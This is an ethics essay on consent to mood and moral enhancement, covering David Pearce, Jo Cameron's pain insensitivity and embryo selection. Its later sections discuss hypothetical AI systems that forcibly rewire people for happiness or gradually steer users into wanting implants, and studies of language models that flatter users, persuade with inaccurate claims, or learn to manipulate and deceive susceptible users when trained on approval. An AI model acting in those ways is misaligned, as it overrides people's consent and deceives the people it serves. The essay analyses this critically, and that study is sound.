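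Nobody can hold an ordinary vote on a secret programme without revealing it. Voters could instead authorise an expert panel to enhance the population later, without the panel telling them when or how. Patients in placebo-controlled trials similarly agree not to be told which pill they are taking, but they agree only for themselves, know what the possible treatments are and can leave. Under the panel, residents who voted against it would be enhanced without their consent, and even its supporters wouldn't know what they had authorised.

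Crutchfield cites survey evidence that many people like to leave policy decisions to others, provided they can look into them when they wish. Austin-Eames reasonably replies that this doesn't suggest they would accept a programme they could never look into. People who delegate a decision usually keep the power to take it back, but that power is useless if they can't find out what the experts have done.

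If people are so morally flawed that they need a drug, letting them choose it may also seem odd. A reader's comment on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) replies that moral education has a similar problem, since the parents and teachers who provide it are flawed too. The commenter concludes that fallible people shouldn't directly impose values on others. That goes too far if it forbids parents to teach their children honesty. Children can argue with their parents and later reject what they were taught, whereas nobody could correct a secret panel, whose members would be just as fallible as the voters.

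A vote also differs from consent because it excludes some of the people affected, such as children and those who move to the town later. The council could hold regular votes so that newcomers have a say, but a moral enhancement might influence later votes. The council could let the effects wear off before each vote, just as the Dutch patient's doctors could lower the current before asking him again. If the enhancement were permanent, only newcomers could vote without its influence.

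## The proposal to abolish suffering for everyone

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposes using biotechnology to end suffering in all humans and eventually in animals. He would change people for their own sake, whereas Crutchfield would do so to prevent a catastrophe. People could agree to nearly everything Pearce proposes, but he also thinks we have a duty to end suffering, so he needs to explain what should happen to anyone who would rather keep the capacity for it.

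### Gradients of well-being

Pearce (2026), in a new edition of a 2007 essay, argues that a painless signal could in principle do everything that suffering does. He adds that evolution favours creatures that reproduce, whether or not they are happy, and that biologists could in principle redesign the mechanisms behind suffering. He concludes that abolishing suffering is possible and morally obligatory. But even if suffering is unnecessary and removable, people may object to losing it, so Pearce also has to assume that it is bad enough to outweigh their objections.

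Pearce wants to change the hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. The essay *Wireheading Done Right* attributes this return to negative feedback within the person. If that is right, better circumstances bring only temporary relief, and lasting relief requires a change in biology. Pearce overstates the case when he says that lottery winners and paraplegics both return to their old level. In the 1978 study usually cited for this, people paralysed in accidents were less happy than the comparison group. The psychologist Richard Lucas later found lasting falls in life satisfaction after serious disability.

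Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, a 2024 blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, explains Pearce's aim with numbers. If ordinary feelings run from -50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy), Pearce would raise the whole range to between +50 and +150. People would still have better and worse days. A man at +120 who put his hand on a stove might drop to +70 and pull it away to feel better. Pearce calls these differences gradients. Under uniform bliss, the man would feel equally wonderful with his hand on or off the stove, so his feelings would give him no reason to move it. Pearce also says that people could keep their present tastes and still prefer Mozart to Morrissey.

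Pearce discusses a more extreme outcome in a collection of forum posts, *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). Someone who wanted only to maximise pleasure might convert people, and everything else within reach, into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible. He thinks classical utilitarianism appears to require this. He tentatively predicts gradients of bliss instead, but finds it plausible that utilitronium will eventually spread. A society that began with the gradients he prefers might therefore not stop there.

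Pearce says he wants to abolish "involuntary" suffering and that people could still choose difficulty and hardship. He would offer parents embryo screening with counselling, which he distinguishes from eugenics partly because the state would not impose it. This suggests that an adult could decline treatment. His comparison with the abolition of slavery is less reassuring, because governments freed slaves without waiting for slaveholders to agree. But a person who declines Pearce's treatment mainly affects herself, whereas slaveholders wanted to keep harming other people.

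### Jo Cameron

Pearce's best evidence that people can live well with very little suffering is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes how she came to the researchers' attention at 66, when she needed only paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced her severely degenerated hip, which she said had never hurt. She had broken a wrist without needing painkillers and often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and that she often forgot words mid-sentence.

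The suspected cause involves anandamide, a chemical the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH breaks it down. Cameron has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active, and she is missing about 8,000 letters of DNA nearby, in a stretch the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four other people. Her son has the deletion without the variant and reports being partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion, and both seem to feel pain normally.

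Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, removed the same stretch of DNA from human kidney cells, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. They also grew skin cells from Cameron and four other women. More than 1,100 genes, including some linked to mood and to the body's own opioids, were at least twice or at most half as active in Cameron's cells as in the others. This is good evidence that the deletion affects FAAH, but much weaker evidence about her temperament, because mood can't be observed in skin cells and the comparison involved only one patient.

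There are also reasons to doubt that these two genetic differences are enough. Alexander reports that somebody searched the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and found several people with the same pattern of mutations and no unusual resistance to pain. This was an informal analysis posted on Twitter, but most earlier claims that a single gene explained a striking trait have failed too. The common variant may have a modest effect on its own. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* reports that among women having breast cancer surgery, those with two copies were less sensitive to cold pain. Cameron's cheerfulness might have other causes, and *The Woman without Pain* (2020), a blog post about Ariel Levy's profile of her in The New Yorker, notes that scientists can't tell how much of her character comes from her mutations.

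Drugs that block FAAH have been disappointing. One raised anandamide in people with knee arthritis but did not relieve their pain, even though Cameron's arthritis was painless. In a 2016 trial of another, one volunteer died and five went to hospital. According to Mikaeili and colleagues, later research traced the harm to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

### The Far Out Initiative

Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in 2023, in conversation with Pearce, to reproduce Cameron's condition. The company planned to use small rings of DNA to silence the two genes in adults at a Caribbean clinic, and to breed farm animals with similar changes. It abandoned this programme in *An Update* (2026), published in May, citing the failed arthritis trial, the people in the UK Biobank and the difficulty of delivering the DNA where it was needed. It also argued that Cameron's genes had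 influenced her brain's development since before birth, so changing an adult's chemistry would not reproduce her condition. If so, her genes are most likely to benefit people who have them from before birth, and those people cannot consent beforehand.

The company now hopes to use focused ultrasound on four brain regions that it associates with chronic suffering, including the lateral habenula, which it links to a sense of defeat. Surgeons would put a window in the skull to let the ultrasound through, so researchers could watch these regions while changing their activity. The aim is to calm constant distress while leaving responses to real threats intact. The first candidates would be people with depression, pain or anxiety that other treatments had not relieved. The company was seeking $100,000 to continue for another year. It reported no experimental results, so its plan is still a hypothesis.

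The Far Out Initiative promises "no coercion" and says its old approach would have sedated people instead of helping them flourish. The promise is welcome, but a government that acquired the technology might not honor it.

The evidence from animals is also limited. Pearce's essay says that researchers were observing gene-edited animals with raised set-points in 2025, but it names no laboratory or publication. *CRISPR*, a 2025 review, describes a more modest experiment in which scientists produced lasting pain relief in mice by suppressing a gene in the nerves that detect injury. The mice moved normally and had no apparent side effects, but nobody knows whether they were happier.

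### Whether people need pain

People born unable to feel any pain often injure themselves, as The Conversation's *The painless woman helps us see how anxiety and fear fit in* points out, and some die in childhood. Habib and colleagues recorded that Cameron had also had numerous cuts and burns, and found multiple scars on her arms and hands. At eight she broke her arm and told nobody for days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scottish woman doesn't feel pain, now researchers think they know why*. If her hip had hurt, she might have seen a doctor before it degenerated so badly. Her admirers still tend to present her as the exception, and the Far Out Initiative's original appeal for money said that she was free of the frequent injuries that make other forms of the condition dangerous.

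Cameron has still lived a long and active life, so the dangers were manageable for her. But she is a poor example of gradients, because she often got no warning until she smelled burning, and Pearce predicts warnings that work without pain.

Whether a painless warning would work is partly an empirical question. In *The Gift of Pain* (1993), the surgeon Paul Brand describes an attempt to build one for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. His team gave them sensors that sounded an alarm under dangerous pressure, but the patients tended to ignore it. The team then replaced the alarm with an electric shock, and patients switched the device off when they wanted to do something that would trigger it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten with a painful shoulder similarly says that he would probably forget a mere piece of information and injure himself again.

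Pearce could reply that a buzzer is too easy to ignore because it comes from outside, while a drop from +120 to +70 would change what the person wanted. That might work, but the drop would have to be unpleasant enough to interrupt someone who was busy or excited, and it isn't obvious that such a feeling would differ much from pain. He may see this difficulty. Farsight, a Danish magazine about the future, describes a stage at which pain would still serve as a signal but be no worse than an annoyance.

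The argument from protection is much weaker for chronic pain. Damaged nerves can cause agony for years after the danger has passed, and migraines don't usually help people get away from anything harmful. Another commenter suggested halving the intensity of all pain. That seems a more sensible goal than removing it, and it would spare people a great deal of suffering.

### Whether people need grief

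Cameron's first husband, who had bipolar disorder, killed himself, and she went back to work the day after the funeral. She has said she isn't cold, and that once you can no longer help one person, you have to help everyone else. Astral Codex Ten reports that she cries at sad films. The New Yorker's profile, which patience_limited quotes in *A world without pain*, describes her negative feelings as limited and bearable, so she may well have grieved in her own way.

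Some people would still think she had missed something, because grief can be part of understanding what a death has taken away. In "Love and Death" (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller considers research showing that many people recover surprisingly quickly from the death of a husband or wife. He argues that this resilience is regrettable in one respect, because it prevents them from fully seeing how much they have lost.

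Under Pearce's scheme, a widow might fall from +120 to +60, think about her husband constantly and want him back. If grief is valuable because it recognises the loss, hers could still have that value. Someone who thinks she must also feel terrible has to explain what the terrible feeling adds. One answer might be that feelings should fit what has happened, so nobody should feel wonderful at their child's funeral. Many people will agree, and that is a good reason for them to refuse the treatment or ask for one that still allows them to grieve, but it is a poor reason to deny relief to a father who still cannot leave the house ten years after his son's death.

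### Nobody agreed to suffer

The best argument against requiring consent is that nobody consented to suffering in the first place. Pearce's supporters can object that a man with inherited depression never agreed to the genes that contribute to it. Requiring a doctor to get his consent before changing his mood therefore seems to favour whatever condition evolution happened to produce.

We can test whether this preference is reasonable by reversing the situation. Suppose everyone had been born like Cameron, and a scientist proposed to make them capable of agony so that they would take better care of their joints. Most people would probably refuse. If we would not choose to gain the capacity for agony, some of our reluctance to lose it may be status quo bias.

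The usual reply is that failing to remove a condition is different from imposing one. Nobody did anything to the depressed man by letting him inherit his genes, but a doctor who secretly injects him does. Similarly, a neighbour doesn't wrong me by failing to clear a fallen tree from my garden, but he would if he climbed over the fence and cut down a tree I liked.

This distinction can't excuse every failure to help. A doctor who could cure the man without sacrificing anything and never mentioned it would behave terribly. But her fault would be failing to offer the cure, which she could correct without forcing him to accept it. Once he has understood the offer and refused it, he has had a say in whether to remain as he is. The argument that suffering is unchosen is therefore weakest when applied to competent people who refuse relief, and they are the people compulsion would affect.

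The argument that people never agreed to suffer is much stronger when nobody can ask the person who is suffering. As late as the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain. The babies had agreed to neither the pain nor the anaesthetic, and giving it would not have overridden any decision of theirs.

### Ten people and one refusal

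Suppose a treatment would give each of ten people five units of welfare, measured as pleasure minus pain. Nine accept, and Ruth refuses. Treating the nine produces 45 units, and treating everyone produces 50 before subtracting the welfare lost by using force.

| View | Nine treated | All ten treated | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hedonism | 45 | 50, minus the costs of force | Treat Ruth if force costs less than 5 |
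| Desire theory, counting people's present wishes | 45 | 45, minus the strength of Ruth's objection | Leave Ruth alone |
| Rights view | 45 | 50, minus the costs of force, but Ruth has been wronged | Leave Ruth alone |

A total hedonist cares only about the sum. If the struggle and the resentment reduce Ruth's happiness by two units, treating her still brings the total to 48, so he should treat her.

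A desire theorist denies that Ruth gains anything by feeling better, because she doesn't want to be treated. The table assumes that the other nine want the treatment enough for it to be worth five units to each of them. Utilitarians have long disagreed about whether to count happiness or what people want. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) finds strong intuitions on both sides and leans towards counting idealised preferences. Counting those preferences protects Ruth less securely than the table suggests. If she refuses because she wrongly believes the treatment is poison, her idealised preference might be to accept it, although the obvious response is to explain the mistake to her. The treatment might also make her want the life it gives her. A theorist who counts those later desires equally could end up agreeing with the hedonist, so Ruth's protection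 depends on giving priority to what she wants now.

Someone who believes in rights can admit that 50 is more than 45 and still leave Ruth alone, because the decision about her mind belongs to her. Some defenders of rights would allow an exception for an enormous gain, but five units for Ruth herself would be far too small.

As a negative utilitarian, Pearce gives priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness. On the strictest version of this view, only reducing suffering counts. If the treatment would take Ruth from -3 to +2, only the first three units matter. If it would take her from +10 to +15, none of them do, so there is no reason to force her.

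Even a total hedonist may have good reasons to forbid force. He can't observe units of welfare, and Ruth may have refused because she knows something about herself that he doesn't. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the treatment would lower her welfare by 40 units instead of raising it by five. Her expected gain is then half a unit, and subtracting the two units lost through force leaves an expected loss of one and a half units.

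Other people may also be afraid that they will be next. If 100 people in the town each lost a twentieth of a unit through worry, their combined loss would cancel Ruth's five units. This safeguard weakens as the programme spreads, because treated people would presumably worry less. Once the authorities had treated everyone, hardly anybody would be frightened of them, making their power easier to abuse.

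Forcing treatment on Ruth could also set a precedent. If it created even a 1 per cent chance that a later government would use the same power to do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be ten units, twice what she could gain. A cautious hedonist might therefore want a strict ban, even though a few forced treatments would do some good.

*Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a book defending the theory, argues that once collective action is properly taken into account, following rules does not produce better results than always doing what maximises pleasure. Even if this is correct, it concerns people who manage to do what is best. Real officials make mistakes and have interests of their own, so a fixed rule may still be the safer policy. But the hedonist has reason to keep his ban only while it produces the most pleasure, so he would have no more reason to apply it to a secret and faultless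 treatment than to object to the secret and faultless experience machines.

### People who are not yet born

If Cameron's condition depends on how her brain developed, parents would have to choose it for a child before birth. Future people can't consent to such a choice, but Pearce points out that parents already choose their children's language and often their religion, and that the same objection would forbid curing inherited diseases. He is right that consent can't be a requirement here, because leaving an embryo's genes alone is also a decision that affects the child, and she can't consent to that either. But this doesn't mean that parents may choose whatever they like, since a child can give up her parents' religion when she grows up but may have no way to change how her brain developed.

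It matters whether the parents select an embryo or edit one. If they have five embryos and implant the one most likely to be cheerful, they don't alter anyone. The child they get would not otherwise have existed, so if her life is worth living, it is hard for her to complain that they made her worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Her parents also could never have asked for her consent. If they edit an embryo, the same child would probably have lived without the change, so she can reasonably ask them to justify it.

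One way to justify it is to argue that she would have agreed if she had been able to decide, which is called hypothetical consent. Her later contentment is weak evidence of this, since the edit may have produced it. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas allows parents and doctors to presume consent only to prevent extreme evils that everyone could be expected to reject. That covers preventing a disease that would keep a child in constant agony, but not giving someone a life that never falls below +50, because some reasonable people want to be able to grieve deeply.

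In a 1999 article on procreation, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin supports a similar distinction with the story of a rich man who drops cubes of gold from a plane onto an island. One cube breaks a man's arm. The man is glad to have the gold, but he still has a complaint, because nobody may injure him without his consent merely to make him better off. He would have no such complaint against a rescuer who broke his arm while pulling him from a fire. Similarly, parents might reasonably risk giving their daughter memory lapses like Cameron's to spare her a lifetime of severe pain. The same risk would be much harder to justify if she would have been cheerful anyway and the aim was to make her ecstatic.

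Parents also have to consider what their child may want as an adult. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, so parents should not close off important choices before a child can make them. This favours waiting until the child is eighteen and can accept or refuse the treatment herself. But she would suffer in the meantime, and if The Far Out Initiative is right about brain development, the treatment might no longer work by then. The argument for acting early is strong if her suffering would be severe, but if it would be ordinary, parents have more reason to leave the choice to her.

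Savulescu has argued since 2001 that parents who can select among embryos should choose the child they expect to have the best life. Pearce's suggestion of screening embryos for well-being follows similar reasoning, but genetic tests cannot yet predict much about how happy a child will be. In a 2016 study of nearly 300,000 people, Aysu Okbay and colleagues found that a score combining many genetic variants explained only about 1 per cent of the differences in well-being.

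Creating people who feel less pain doesn't require their consent, because they don't yet exist, but a programme to do so would still involve people who can refuse. To screen or edit every embryo, a state would have to make women conceive through IVF, with hormone injections and an operation to collect their eggs. A woman who wanted to conceive in the usual way would have grounds to object, even if the resulting children had none.

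## A machine instructed to make people happy

Officials could impose Pearce's treatment on everyone only if they were willing to force it on people who refused. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed an imaginary case in which nobody intends to force anyone. Engineers instruct an extremely powerful machine to make people happy, and it rewires their brains while they protest. People disagree about whether anything that really understood human beings could mistake forced happiness for kindness. This disagreement also led to a less violent possibility, in which the machine gets people to ask for the rewiring themselves. Recent experiments on persuasion and flattery provide some evidence about this possibility.

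### The drip and the jars

In a 2012 article for The New Yorker, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, suggested that it might be easier for a similar machine to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia for people as they are now. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes both passages in order to attack them.

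A dopamine drip would probably disappoint, because very little dopamine passes from the blood into the brain, but the machine could use whatever worked.

A simple calculation shows why such a machine might choose the jars. Suppose it scores each of eight billion people's happiness from 0 to 10 and picks the plan with the highest expected total. Better medicine and easier work would raise the average to 7, for a total of 56 billion. Rewiring would raise it to 10, for a total of 80 billion, but with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and scoring zero. The expected total from rewiring is therefore 72 billion, so the machine chooses it. It counts people's protests only as a brief drop in their happiness, which ends with the operation.

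Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had earlier imagined a machine that learned to recognise happiness from photographs of smiling people. Once powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that people who argue this way imagine a sensible spirit inside the machine, reading its instructions and correcting any mistakes. Even a machine that excluded smiley faces would still make as many smiling human faces as it could.

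The obvious precaution is to have the machine check with its programmers. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good idea but saw a way it could fail. A machine that has to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most effectively by rewiring them to approve of everything, including the rewiring.

### Could a clever machine be so wrong?

Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, thinks these stories contradict themselves. They describe a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity that still believes benevolence might involve doing something to people violently against their will. If a person proposed to make everybody happy by forcing them into bottles, most of us would doubt his sanity, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing.

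Sanity is a poor test here because sane people can hold theories that imply we should force happiness on someone, as total hedonism may in Ruth's case. Most people find that conclusion horrifying, but a person can reach it without misunderstanding anything.

In the discussion of his essay the following year, Loosemore explained the contradiction more narrowly. He said the machine forces people to do something as they scream in protest, while claiming that they asked for it. This is a better objection, since a hedonist who forced treatment on Ruth wouldn't need to pretend that she had requested it. But it applies only to a machine that is supposed to do what people asked, not to one built simply to maximise happiness.

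Loosemore's main argument is that any intelligent system would know its conclusions can be wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities may be wrong and it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. Yet when the programmers tell the machine in the story that the drip is an obvious design error, it carries on as if it could not be mistaken. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, adds that a machine with this fault would have made similar mistakes throughout its development and so would never have become powerful.

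He also rejects Yudkowsky's story about the programmers, because a machine that has to consult them before acting should consult them before rewiring their brains. He suspects Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides every other instruction, when a designer could easily give efficiency a low priority.

Each of them is right about a different instruction. Suppose an honest correction to the code would leave the programmers 60 per cent satisfied, while rewiring them would leave them 100 per cent satisfied. A machine told to maximise their satisfaction should rewire them, as Yudkowsky says. A machine forbidden to do anything they haven't already approved would have to ask them first. The second instruction is much safer, but it is harder to write than it looks, because the way the machine words a request can affect the answer, and it can't get prior approval for the wording of every request.

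### Knowing what people meant

A reader of the longer essay gave the usual reply to Loosemore. Suppose the programmers write a rule, B001, that is meant to capture benevolence but captures only pleasure. A sufficiently intelligent machine could work out that they really wanted a different rule, B002, and still follow B001, because it was built to maximise B001. Loosemore answered that the reader was repeating the position his essay had refuted.

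People often understand a purpose without adopting it. An accountant may know why Parliament created a tax relief for farmers and still use it to help a banker who has bought a field. Couples who use contraception usually know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but don't conclude that they are making a mistake. Knowing the purpose doesn't oblige them to share it, and the same could be true of a machine that knew what its programmers had meant.

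Another commenter pointed out that doubt about facts is different from doubt about goals. In the example of the jars, a machine that allowed for its own errors might raise its estimate of the risk from 10 to 35 per cent. The expected total from rewiring would then fall to 52 billion, less than the 56 billion from medicine and easier work, so the machine would not rewire people. But its goal would still be to maximise happiness, and a safer operation would make the jars the better plan again. The same distinction weakens Loosemore's argument about development, because a machine that reasoned well in pursuit of the wrong goal could become powerful, even if one that reasoned badly about everything might never do so.

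Loosemore's better reply is that designers don't have to separate a machine's goals from its knowledge. He proposed a system in which large numbers of weak constraints would influence every decision, as he thinks they do in human brains. The machine could not then put everybody in jars because of a single definition of happiness, since that plan would conflict with thousands of other things it had learned about people. He expected such machines to be inherently stable.

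If designers can build the checking system Loosemore describes, a powerful machine asked to make people happy won't inevitably put them in jars. His critics show that intelligence alone doesn't prevent that outcome. Someone has to make the machine act on what people meant, and Loosemore accepts this when he relies on designers to add the system. He and his critics mainly disagree about how difficult that would be.

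AI has since moved closer to Loosemore's picture in one respect. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from text and people's ratings, and no line of code in them defines happiness, so the literal-minded genie is a less useful model of how they might go wrong. But developers still have to reward something they can measure, and if they reward approval, training may favour whatever produces it.

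### Forcing everyone and allowing some

Loosemore objected to compulsion. In the 2015 discussion, he said he wouldn't call someone insane for proposing to let people wirehead if they believed it would make them happy, and he accepted that voluntary wireheading raises serious, unanswered questions. If Buddhist monks asked a machine to help them into a state resembling the dopamine drip, that would be their decision.

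To keep the choice voluntary, Loosemore suggested that the machine check whether each plan gives people a choice or forces something on them. It would first ask a sample of people about any plan that used force. If it found any hint of an objection, it would ask everyone on Earth, and a single objection would stop it from forcing the plan on anybody. If even experts couldn't understand a plan, people could refuse it for that reason.

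This would protect Ruth. It might also prevent a quarantine during a deadly epidemic, because among eight billion people somebody would object. The veto is much easier to defend for changes to people's own minds, where the machine could treat those who agreed and leave the others alone. The veto also requires the machine to recognise force that isn't physical. Loosemore thought a machine with a rich enough understanding of people would treat psychological manipulation as force, because manipulation involves intentional deception. But a machine could also wear someone down with true statements, or raise every subject when he was tired and lonely.

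### Getting people to ask for it

Another participant thought a clever enough machine wouldn't need violence. It could arrange people's choices so that they gradually came to want the monks' state. People agree to eat tasty food, then something slightly tastier, and they could keep consenting to slightly more pleasurable steps until they reached wireheading.

Loosemore called this guesswork and said there was no evidence that a machine could do it. He also said that if the machine first asked people for permission to influence their choices in this way, they would refuse, and the checking system would then stop it.

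Suppose Colin, a retired bus driver who lives alone, has an AI assistant trained to raise the satisfaction he reports each evening. It recommends music he likes, then a headset that gently stimulates his brain, then longer sessions, and after two years an implant. He agrees every time, though he would have refused the implant if the assistant had offered it on the first evening.

Colin's refusal on the first evening wouldn't necessarily make his later agreement worthless. A doctor might suggest that an unfit patient walk round the park, hoping he will eventually run a marathon, even if he would laugh at that idea now. But the doctor would presumably tell him about this hope if he asked, and he could give up running at any time. If the assistant recommended the music because it made an implant more likely, and concealed this, Colin lacked information he would have wanted at every step.

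The possible safeguards would restrict the machine in different ways:

| Instruction | Rewiring by force | Leading people there by small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise happiness | Permitted if it scores highest | Permitted if it scores highest |
| Maximise approval afterwards | Permitted, since rewired people approve | Permitted |
| Get approval before each change | Forbidden | Permitted if people say yes each time |
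| Get approval for the destination and the methods of influence too | Forbidden | Permitted only if people agree to be led there |

Only the last instruction deals with Colin's case. It is also the hardest to follow, because the assistant would have to know which of its remarks were attempts to influence him.

### How persuasive the machines are

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after discussing it with a model. The study covered 707 political issues, and a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive system moved opinion by about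 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, which looks more like reasoning with them than bypassing their judgment. But the more persuasive systems tended to be less accurate, and about 30 per cent of the strongest one's claims were inaccurate. Someone who changes his mind because of false claims was given reasons to consider, but bad ones. If he then agrees to a change in his brain, he doesn't meet the information condition for consent.

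Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn a bonus for being persuasive. Both tried to steer participants in an online quiz towards particular answers, some of them wrong. Participants gave the answer they were steered towards about 68 per cent of the time with the model and about 60 per cent with the human persuaders. They could earn money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist the wrong ones.

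These results weaken Loosemore's charge of guesswork, at least against the claim that a machine can change people's minds through conversation. But moving someone's view of a tax policy by 16 points is much less than making him want to spend his life on a wire, and he may have had no strong opinion about the tax. In one of Hackenburg's follow-ups, only about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. An assistant that talked to Colin every evening could keep renewing the effect, but these experiments don't show whether it would grow or he would stop listening.

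### Training for approval

Colin's assistant can change him without planning to if its training rewards answers he likes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the controls on flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI went ahead partly because users who tried it seemed to like it, so including users' approval in the safety check helped a flattering model get released.

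The problem is wider than one update. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, flattering answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants still rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who relied on their ratings would therefore have chosen the model that did them more harm.

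The closest experiment to Yudkowsky's story about the programmers is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to get positive ratings from other models playing users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users who rewarded this behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. In one conversation, a model told a recovering addict called Pedro to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through his working week.

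Pedro was not a real person, and the experiment did not involve rewiring anyone's brain. Real people might have been harder to manipulate, or might have complained. But the experiment shows that training for approval can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. It also shows why testing a system on a few hundred people might miss the problem, since most of them would see only its good behaviour.

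Evidence from real conversations is less dramatic. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that might distort people's beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was severe potential for distorted beliefs, at roughly one in 1,300. At that rate, a service that handled ten million conversations a day would still produce over 7,000 of this kind daily. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. The study measured this potential and usually couldn't determine whether any harm followed.

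Longer use might also change what people want without making their lives better. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, varying how strongly a model acted as if it wanted a relationship with them. After a month, they found signs that people continued to want its company but no clear benefit to their psychological health. This resembles the split between wanting and liking in research on electrodes, though wanting another chat is far weaker than the compulsion of the woman who turned her dial all day.

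### Which Colin to serve

A developer might try to solve the problem by telling the assistant to satisfy Colin's preferences, but the assistant can also change those preferences. Suppose that on the first evening he would rate a night at his bowls club at 6 and one with the headset at 2. After a month of encouragement, he would rate the club at 3 and the headset at 9. The assistant should leave him at the club if it goes by his original preferences, but should encourage him to use the headset if it goes by his later ones, because 9 is higher than either rating of the club.

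If the developer always counts later preferences, the assistant is rewarded for creating ones that are easy to satisfy. It would then produce the approval used to judge it, like an electrode that made patients grateful. Always counting the original preferences would mean that the assistant must keep serving them even after Colin outgrows them. Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and found that each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

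Colin's consent could settle part of this. People sometimes ask others to change their tastes. For example, a woman who finds opera boring might take a course because she would like to enjoy it. Colin could likewise ask the assistant to make him fonder of his own company, which would give it a reason to try. But if he had asked only for music, it would not have his permission to change him in this way, however highly he later rated the headset.

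## What people value, and what that can settle

Colin's ratings after a month of encouragement are poor evidence of what is good for him, because the assistant helped produce them. Answers from tens of thousands of people in very different countries look like better evidence, since no single company or doctor has shaped them all. Psychologists and legal scholars have collected such answers about values, hidden influence and consent.

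### The order of people's values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised a questionnaire that lists 56 or 57 values, such as honesty, wealth and pleasure. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from -1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance), and Schwartz sorts most of the values into ten types. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) averages the ratings within each country to check whether the types rank in the same order across countries. The main samples were adults in 13 countries, including factory workers in Shanghai and a cross-section of the French population. Schwartz and Bardi repeated the comparison with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54.

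Benevolence, meaning care for the people one is close to, came first among the adults, the teachers and the students. Self-direction, or thinking and choosing for oneself, came second in all three groups, although among the adults it tied with universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare and for nature. Security, conformity and achievement followed in varying order. Pleasure was seventh each time, and stimulation, tradition and power were the bottom three. The average correlation between one country's ratings and those of the other countries was 0.92 for the adults, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students, where 1 means perfect agreement.

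Countries can disagree more than one might expect from those figures. Suppose a country's ranking matched the average, except that self-direction and conformity swapped places, putting conformity second and self-direction fifth. Its rank correlation with the average would still be about 0.89, slightly above the median for the teachers (0.88). Yet people there might think quite differently from people elsewhere about a doctor who overrules a patient.

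Some societies do differ in roughly this way. In every sample of Black African students and teachers, conformity ranked first and self-direction was unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines answered similarly. Schwartz and Bardi warn that several of these samples gave unreliable data, perhaps because the questionnaire asks people to rate abstract ideas out of context. But the 13 adult samples could not have shown the African pattern, because the only Africans in them were employed White South Africans, who matched the average more closely than any other group.

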